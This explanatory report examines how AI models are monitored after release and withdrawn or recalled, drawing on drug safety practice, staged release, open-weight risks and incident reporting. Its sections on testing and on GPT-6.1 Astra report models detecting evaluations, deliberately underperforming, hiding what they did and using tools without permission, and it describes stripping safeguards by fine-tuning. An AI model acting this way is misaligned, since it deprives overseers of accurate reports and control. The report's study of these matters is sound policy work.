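# Monitoring AI models after release and withdrawing them when release cannot be undone

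## What monitoring, withdrawal and recall mean for drugs and for AI models

Post-deployment monitoring means gathering and studying evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) model's behaviour and effects once people are using it. When the evidence points to harm, a developer may limit the model, return to an earlier version or stop supplying it. Medicine has an older, similar practice called pharmacovigilance, which involves detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines in use. Several recent proposals for monitoring AI models borrow from it.

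Some harms appear only in wide use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops to explain why tests before release miss them. Developers test in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can give different outputs for the same input, so one clean result proves little. Some models can also detect an evaluation, so they may behave differently in real use. Tests also cover far fewer conversations than a released model will handle. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about a hundred failures daily.

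A developer's options for dealing with a harm it discovers after release depend on who holds copies of the model. A trained model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that these numbers determine what output the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. With a hosted model, the operator keeps the weights and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

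People who download weights often make derivative models. They may train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), store its weights at lower precision (quantization), remove some of the weights (pruning) or merge several models into one. NTIA notes that these changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also use them to remove safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that a professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once, after which ordinary users can download the altered version and run it.

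### How far each form of release can be undone

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts release options into seven levels by what users can do with a model. A shorter ranking by who can switch off the copies is more useful for thinking about withdrawal.

A limited preview is the easiest form of release to undo, because the developer keeps the weights and has chosen each user. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone but restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a selected group it calls Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

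The operator of a hosted service open to the public can shut it off in an evening and turn it on again later. On 12 June, days after that launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. An operator cannot take back the text, code and advice that users already have, and a public service will have given out much more of these than a preview.

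Some developers also let cloud companies run copies of a model for the cloud companies' own customers. The weights then sit on machines that the developer does not operate, so a shutdown needs the cloud company's cooperation. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the restoration of 1 July as covering the Claude API, the programming tool Claude Code and other platforms that Anthropic controls. Withdrawing or restoring a model on a cloud company's platform takes a separate decision and separate work. Still, these companies are few and known, and the developer can bind them by contract.

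The *International AI Safety Report* states that nobody can roll back all existing copies of downloadable weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can delete the files. This stops many casual users, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted. Some developers give up even the option of deletion. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

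Running a large model takes expensive hardware, even for someone who already has a copy. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even at reduced precision, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Most people with the file could not run it at home. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. Small models lack this point of control. Solaiman and colleagues note that a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, runs on a personal computer.

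A developer can move down this ranking at any time but cannot move back up from the bottom. This is the main argument for staged release, which means widening access in steps and deciding after each one whether to continue. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, a model that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, in August 2026. The company gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

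Whether to take the last step often depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. Considering marginal risk helps avoid singling out open weights for dangers that a search engine poses equally. But NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large total risk.

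### Four responses to a harmful model

A restriction keeps a model available but limits who may use it, how much, or for what. A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. A withdrawal ends further supply. A recall aims to retrieve, repair or disable the copies that users already have. Its success is usually measured by the completion rate, which is the share of recalled items still in use that have been repaired, returned or disabled.

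European law distinguishes withdrawal from recall in the same way. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a withdrawal is any measure that aims to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". A recall aims at the system's return to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use of" a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal in the legal sense therefore does not affect existing copies. Amendments to the Act in 2026 changed neither definition.

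Both definitions fit published weights poorly. Returning a downloaded file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy, so the only useful forms of recall are taking the model out of service or disabling it. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition of recall therefore does not cover a copy on a hobbyist's own computer, which is among the hardest copies to find. The distinction between withdrawal and recall hardly matters for a hosted model, because an operator who stops the service also disables every copy.

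| Form of release | Who runs the copies | Restriction or rollback | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | The developer, for users it has chosen | The developer acts alone | The developer closes access | Same act as withdrawal |
| Hosted service | The developer, for anyone who signs up | The developer acts alone, for all users at once | The developer closes access | Same act as withdrawal |
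| Copies at cloud partners | Partner companies | Each partner must apply the change | Each partner must stop serving the model | Each partner must also delete its copy |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Users choose whether to adopt a new version | The developer and hosting sites can remove the files | Nobody can reach all the copies |

### From pharmacovigilance to algorithmovigilance

A drug reaches the market with known gaps in the evidence. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that trials before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and tend to leave out the very young, the old and patients with other illnesses or other medicines. A trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of finding even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. After approval, regulators collect spontaneous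 reports of suspected harm, which patients, doctors and others send in unprompted. They can add active surveillance, which means searching records of use for harm. Either source may produce a signal, meaning evidence of a new or increased harm that deserves investigation but falls short of proof. If investigation supports the signal, the regulator or manufacturer may change the label, restrict who can receive the drug or, in some cases, withdraw it. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes the work as a cycle whose last phase is monitoring the consequences of the regulator's decision.

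In 2021, the medical informatics researcher Peter Embí proposed an equivalent of drug safety monitoring for health care algorithms and named it algorithmovigilance. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024) uses the term for the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects" of such algorithms. Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into five principles, each with a counterpart in drug safety.

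The paper first recommends evaluating a hospital's AI tool after approval, using new data from later years, other institutions and other clinical settings. The tool's maker should publish the findings periodically, as drug companies do in their safety updates. Error rates alone are not enough, because harm also arises from how staff use a tool. The paper cites a study of an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand, which examined the system's effects on patients and on nurses' decisions.

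The next principle, case reporting, is that anyone who comes into contact with the system, including patients, should be able to report a suspected harm. Automatic logs record each step a program took but often don't show what was happening in the clinic, so a report should give the software version, the equipment, the sequence of events and the working conditions. Data standardisation is also a principle, because reports are of little use together unless they share a vocabulary. Drug regulators have a common dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, but two hospitals that encounter the same AI failure may code it differently, so that nobody connects the cases.

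To assess causality, doctors can stop a suspect drug to see whether the symptom goes away, or give it again to see whether it returns. The AI counterpart is to reproduce the error under the same conditions and then remove or vary components one at a time, since the fault may lie in a scanner or in the software that prepares the images. Finally, the authors want makers to publish their findings in a document for clinicians that lists known adverse events by seriousness and frequency, a plainer one for patients, and a public database.

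The article proposes this programme but does not test whether it reduces harm. Current practice falls well short of it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

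Later writers have applied the idea outside medicine. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on drug safety, where most adverse events are minor and a few are severe, to argue that a monitoring system should be designed to detect the severe ones, even if it handles the average case less well. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes separate baselines for different groups of users, because a jump in session length might mean healthy engagement among adults but dependency among adolescents.

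### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug is a fixed substance, so investigators can pool reports from different years. A hosted model may change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, so a report that omits the version may describe a model that no longer runs. Balendran and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are easier to update than drugs, but add that regulators mostly approve "locked" medical AI, which does not change after approval. Their comparison with drugs is stronger for locked products than for a general chatbot.

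A drug also has a short list of approved uses, which gives doctors a basis for judging whether an effect is adverse, but general-purpose models have no such list. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that, even within health care, monitoring designed for a model with one task and a defined group of patients does not carry over to a generalist model. It proposes organising monitoring around the model's capabilities instead.

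Deliberate misuse is even harder to fit into the comparison with drugs. People abuse medicines too, but pharmacovigilance relies largely on patients and doctors who want the harm to stop. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has every reason to hide it, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. A scheme built on voluntary reports will tend to undercount these cases. Open weights add to the problem because, as Tse and colleagues stress, the developer can neither observe how people use the model nor trace a misuse to its source.

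The most important difference for withdrawal is that patients use drugs up. Once supply stops, the remaining drugs run out or expire, so exposure falls even if nobody collects them. If a regulator does need to recover the stock, the amount is finite. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that in the 1930s the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve shipments of one drug. Model weights do not run out, and anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing, so stopping the supply does little by itself to end exposure.

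In other respects the developer of a hosted model is better placed than any drug company. It can log use as it happens, whereas a drug company depends heavily on what patients and doctors choose to report. It can limit how fast an account sends requests or block the account, and it can apply a fix to every copy it hosts at once. Causality is also easier to test, because an investigator who has the saved inputs and the old version can repeat a suspected failure many times without endangering anyone, while a doctor who gives a suspect drug again puts the patient at risk. But logging use and saving inputs raise privacy concerns. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the concerns about monitored APIs, particularly where users enter sensitive or proprietary data, and Balendran and colleagues note that for medical systems the analysis requires access to patients' health records.

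## Before release: choosing a form of release that can still be changed

Developers have to choose a form of release before the public has used the model, so they can base the choice only on test results and an estimate of what the tests missed.

### What a clean test result leaves open

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating how high a model's failure rate could be even if it passes every test. If a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts, its chance of passing n independent test prompts in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A developer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

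If a developer runs 100,000 test prompts and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a test of this size cannot show that. Lowering the upper bound to one dangerous answer a day would take three billion test prompts with no dangerous answers, as many prompts as the service handles in three days. By the same calculation, a side effect that never appears in a drug trial of 3,000 people may still affect one patient in 1,000.

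Some evaluations at leading developers are smaller than this example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding tool. The model seriously misbehaved in some of them, about half as often as an earlier model did. But a type of failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur in as many as one task in 18,000.

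The rule holds only if the test prompts resemble real use, the trials are independent and the graders notice every failure. If graders catch only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles. Testers often write deliberately hard prompts, which uncover more failures than a random sample would but reveal little about how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The company had pushed the model to evade its monitors, so the result doesn't show whether the model would ever do this unprompted.

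### The cost of a release that nobody can undo

A failure that testing missed does more damage if the developer cannot stop it. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that would cause 100 units of harm a month. On a hosted service, the developer takes two months to detect the flaw and stop the model. If the developer publishes the weights, people keep using the model for its useful life of 24 months. Expected harm is 0.05 × 100 × 2 = 10 units for the hosted model and 0.05 × 100 × 24 = 120 units for the published one. The extra 110 units result from the developer's inability to withdraw the published model.

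Hosting has this advantage only if somebody finds the flaw. If detection takes a year, the expected harm of hosting rises to 60, and if the developer never finds the flaw, hosting is no better than publishing. A shutdown after two months also prevents nothing if the flaw does all its damage in the first week, for example through a single large cyberattack.

Counting only marginal risk can shrink all of these figures. Suppose nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, because people would get the same help from another model. The release then adds only 10 units of harm a month. Expected harm falls to 1 for the hosted model and 12 for the published one, so the extra expected harm from irreversibility falls from 110 to 11.

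Publishing also brings benefits that a hosted service cannot provide. Over 24 months, these would outweigh the original 110 units if they were worth more than about 4.6 units a month. With the discount for marginal risk, 0.46 units a month would be enough. Two people who agree on the chance of a flaw can therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about what else is available to users or what openness is worth. Both are hard to measure. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, found the marginal risk unclear for both weapons and cyberattacks.

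### Staged release

A developer that stages a release looks for flaws while it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. The company at first refused to publish the full model, saying it was too dangerous (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). It published a small version in February of that year, then larger ones, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not have reversed any of these steps, but because it gave everyone a weaker model first, an early mistake would have made only that weaker model impossible to withdraw.

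Developers of hosted models now usually keep the model the same and widen the group of users. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on the model over this risk.

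Users can send many prompts during a stage that lasts a few days, but victims and outside researchers have little time to notice harm. Completing a stage justifies starting the next only if the developer decided beforehand what to measure and which results would stop the release. The table sets out a reasonable minimum.

| Stage | What the developer should measure before going further | What the stage cannot reveal |
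|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Whether the model stays within its instructions and reports its actions accurately | How it behaves with unfamiliar users and tasks |
| Limited preview | Severe failures per task in real work, and how well safeguards hold against skilled testers | Very rare failures, and misuse by people the developer would never have selected |
| Public hosted service | Severe failures at scale, patterns of misuse, and the time from a first failure to a fix | What the model can do once somebody removes its safeguards |
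| Fine-tuning through an API | What users can train the model to do while the developer keeps the weights | The effect of other changes, such as pruning or merging |

The rule of three helps a developer decide how large to make each stage of a release. If the developer detects no severe failures in a preview of three million tasks, and its monitors catch every such failure, the upper bound on the rate of severe failures is one per million tasks. If the monitors catch only a quarter of them, the bound is four per million. These bounds apply only to users like those in the preview, and vetted organisations do not represent the general public well.

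A staged release can also miss a flaw. Suppose the developer in the earlier example hosts the model for two months and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing wrong. Let d be the chance that it detects a flaw that exists. If the hosted months count towards the 24, expected harm is 120 − 110d units. That is 32 units if the developer detects 80% of serious flaws and 65 if it detects half. If it detects none, staging only postpones the harm. The detection rate also affects how much the developer can conclude from finding nothing. After two clean months, the chance that the model has a serious flaw falls from 5% to about 1% with 80% detection, but only to about 4.5% with 10% detection.

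For some dangers of published weights, d is close to zero during an ordinary hosted stage. Users of a hosted model cannot alter the weights to strip out its safeguards, so the developer never sees what the stripped model would do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to narrow this gap. A developer can keep the weights but let users fine-tune the model through an API. A developer that aims to publish the weights has a reason to leave the training data largely unrestricted, because it wants to see realistic misuse. With few restrictions, people with bad intentions have little reason to disguise their data.

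Other intermediate forms of release are less mature. A developer can split a model so that some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's servers. Exchanging data between them slows the model down, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines, requires specialised equipment. A developer could also publish encrypted weights and keep sole control over preparing the inputs, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. For now, a developer that wants a reversible stage before publication will mostly rely on ordinary hosting and a fine-tuning API.

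### Testing weights as an attacker would alter them

Before releasing a model, a developer can also modify it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model on security contests in which a program must break into a practice system. It then compared the modified versions with other open and closed models.

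OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the work as an answer to two questions. The first was whether attackers could bring the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, up to the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with training methods as good as the company's own. The altered versions also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and report that the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

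This is much better evidence than a test of the model with its safeguards intact. It is limited partly because OpenAI could test only with the methods of 2025, while the weights remain available to anyone who develops better ones. Most research on tampering also focuses on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging and several other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards. They note that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

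The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because nobody had shown that those models were safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. These results support OpenAI's view that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, but the makers of the Chinese models had reported no equivalent tests.

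In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, found that Meta had published its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. It also found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing.

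Chinese practice is changing, at least in written frameworks. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.ai, argue that the test thresholds for extra precautions should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Restricted access and the operator's safeguards reduce the risk from a hosted model, whereas a dangerous ability in published weights is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. The framework would also judge a release by who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society can withstand the harm. It also considers that few groups can run and fine-tune the largest models.

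### Stopping before launch: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched at the start of that month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cited the Wall Street Journal's report that in internal tests the model tried to hide what it had or had not done during a task and used outside tools and services without asking permission. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, and these faults are especially serious in a model that people leave to work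 alone.

Stopping at that point was less disruptive than any later withdrawal would have been. No customer had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra, and no copy was in use outside the company's control. Users could continue with GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI did not have to interrupt a service or arrange a replacement. By contrast, when Anthropic had to disable two released models in June, every customer lost access to them at once. OpenAI did give up a launch planned for October and had to wait longer for a return on its development work. It later released another version, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model.

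The decision still required judging how much caution is useful. Kobie reports that Jain told journalists that developers must balance keeping a model within its assigned scope against the risk of making it lazy, so that it gives up when a task becomes difficult. A threshold that no useful model could meet would have drawbacks too. Cancelling a launch also doesn't prevent harm during development, when a model may already have access to tools and networks. Jain said that OpenAI wanted safety during internal development as well as after release.

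Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. The warning applies to any model that a developer releases to replace a cancelled one.

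### The dispute over publishing weights

Open weights offer benefits that hosting can only partly replace. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also let outside auditors check a developer's claims. NTIA points out that companies can use open models to defend their networks without sending sensitive data to another firm. Tse and colleagues add that open models can work in places without reliable internet, be adapted to languages that large developers neglect, and increase competition in a market that a few companies dominate.

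Many users benefit from the fact that a released model cannot be recalled. A hospital or small business that runs its own copy can keep working when a provider closes a service or a government orders it shut. The monetary value of this benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software. In one study, open-source software was projected to contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run.

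Even so, they argue that models should be released in tiers, with a model becoming more open only when there is credible evidence that its developer and others can manage the risks. They note that widespread catastrophic misuse has not occurred, but do not accept this as evidence of safety, because models' abilities are advancing quickly and a dangerous threshold may become apparent only after somebody has crossed it. They also object to the lack of common standards, which means that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any evaluation.

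In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, argues that a government should block a model's release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would fail if users could download an equivalent model from another country. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or comparable damage to society, not ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but expected that one eventually would.

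Buytaert once favoured a regulator for software modelled on the FDA but abandoned the idea because general-purpose models, unlike drugs, have no list of approved uses. Buytaert now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with separate duties for manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. For AI this would mean duties for the developer that tests a model, the site that distributes it, the company that connects it to data and tools, and the person who misuses it. This approach works well for accidents, since a company can limit what its own product can do, but less well against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person controls every safeguard after the download.

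The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Buytaert's test limits only a government's power to forbid publication, while Özcan and colleagues also address developers and standard-setters. A developer could follow the tiers voluntarily in a country that applied Buytaert's test. The positions do conflict over what to do when evidence is missing. Under the tiered approach, the 5% chance of a serious flaw in the earlier example would be a reason to keep the model hosted until further testing lowered the figure. Buytaert's test would not let a government intervene on a 5% chance, particularly of a harm well short of catastrophe.

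The US government took a position between them in 2024. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open models and prepare to act, but not restrict publication in the meantime. The evidence then gave little reason for restrictions. NTIA found that no current language model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. This finding applied to the models of 2024, and NTIA expected that later ones might be more dangerous.

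Monitoring before restricting is difficult with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them once there is evidence that the model is dangerous. That evidence can still guide the decision about the next model. Hosted models can also give advance notice of what open models will be able to do, because the best open models have generally followed the best closed ones after a delay. Casper and colleagues put that delay at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. If it still holds, the abilities that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 could appear in downloadable weights during 2027, and governments have until then to decide how they would respond.

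## Collecting reports of harm from users and outsiders

Once a model is in use, people often provide the first evidence of harms that testing missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system can also reveal harms that regulators did not think to list in advance. Drug regulators have collected such reports for decades, and their experience shows both how to handle reports and how many cases go unreported.

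### From a side effect to a database entry

If a patient develops a rash a week after starting an antibiotic, the patient, a doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist can report it. In Britain the report goes to the Yellow Card scheme, and in the United States to the FDA's FAERS database. European reports go into EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency runs. People can also tell the manufacturer, which must by law pass reports on.

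A valid report of an adverse drug reaction needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Initials or an age are enough to identify the patient, and nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction. These minimal requirements bring reports in early, but many contain too little information to assess. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports had enough detail to judge causality. In a Spanish study of 824 reports of serious reactions, 17.5% omitted the time between starting the drug and the reaction, without which an assessor may be unable to tell whether the reaction began before the patient took the drug.

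Staff then look for duplicates, since the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same rash. They compare ages, dates, drugs and reactions, and link the reports that describe the same case. They also code each description with the MedDRA dictionary, so an analyst can count "itchy red spots" and "skin eruption" together.

An assessor then judges how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. One common tool, the Naranjo scale, has ten questions whose answers add or subtract points. The rash scores two points for starting after the patient took the drug, one for clearing when the patient stopped, and two if nothing else is likely to have caused it. A total of five to eight means "probable", and nine or more means "definite". Aung and colleagues caution that such tools have significant limitations. Finally, the national agency shares the report with VigiBase, the World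 Health Organization's global database, where analysts can compare cases from many countries.

### How much the reports miss

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for adverse drug reactions and checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, and the median for specific serious reactions was still 85%.

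Even dramatic drug reactions go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin blister and peel away, and many patients die. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study that counted 674 cases over six years, only 4% of which had been reported to the national programme. Reporting varies widely, however, and staff at one Australian hospital had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Most of this research is old, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that later changes in reporting rules have made many of the estimates out of date.

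Doctors in one survey said they had not reported an adverse drug reaction because it was already well known (75.6%), too trivial (71.1%) or not clearly due to the drug (66.3%). *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients most often failed to report out of ignorance, because they did not recognise the reaction or did not know they could report it. Others thought reporting took too long, or had heard nothing back after an earlier report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* surveyed health professionals, 55 of whom had never filed a report. Of these, 78% said they would have reported a suspected reaction if they had ever noticed one, so a shorter form would not have produced reports from them.

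Under-reporting makes it hard to estimate how many people a harm has affected. Suppose a developer receives 30 reports of a harm. If people report 6% of cases, the true number is 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500. It is 300 if they report 10%, and 1,500 if they report 2%. The developer cannot learn from research on drugs which of these shares applies to its own users.

Even an accurate count of cases does not give the rate of harm. The expected number of reports is N × h × s, where N is the number of uses, h is the chance of harm per use and s is the share of harms that people report. If reports double while use triples and s stays the same, h has fallen by a third. Reports can also double without any change in h, for example when news coverage prompts more victims to come forward.

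German drug reports show how much the share of harms that people report can change. Dubrall and colleagues divided the number of reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. Between 2012 and 2020, the rate tripled from 4.1 to 12.6 reports per 10,000 patients. Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000, so the drugs had almost certainly not become three times as harmful. Most of the increase came from consumers' reports of minor reactions, which rose 32.5-fold, largely after a rule requiring companies to forward such reports took full effect in late 2017.

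### Where people can report an AI harm

The AI channels open in 2026 were built for different purposes, and none supplies everything an investigator needs.

| Channel | Model version | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback inside a product | The developer can attach it automatically | The developer can look it up | Only if the user describes it |
| Flaw disclosure programmes | Often only the model's name | Not collected | Often none, because a flaw may not have hurt anyone yet |
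| AI Incident Database | Only if the source gives it | Not collected | Harm as the press or another source described it |
| OECD monitor | Only if a news article gives it | Not collected | Type and severity of harm, inferred from news |
| EU reports on high-risk systems | Software and firmware versions | Focus on affected users | Serious harm, in reports that authorities need not publish |

Feedback from inside a product can give the developer the conversation, which is the best evidence of what the model did. Outsiders rarely see this feedback. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's form for reporting content was the only one that provided for neither coordination with other organisations nor public disclosure.

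Flaw disclosure programmes are mainly for security researchers and sometimes offer a reward. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to fill in a separate form for each. FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to many recipients. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

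Two public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news. Volunteers submit articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify clusters of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first database and 9,218 in the second, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that had not yet caused harm. Neither figure comes from a broad sample of the public. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions.

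The OECD total also includes many repeats, because the monitor may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 85 entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, four individual cases remained.

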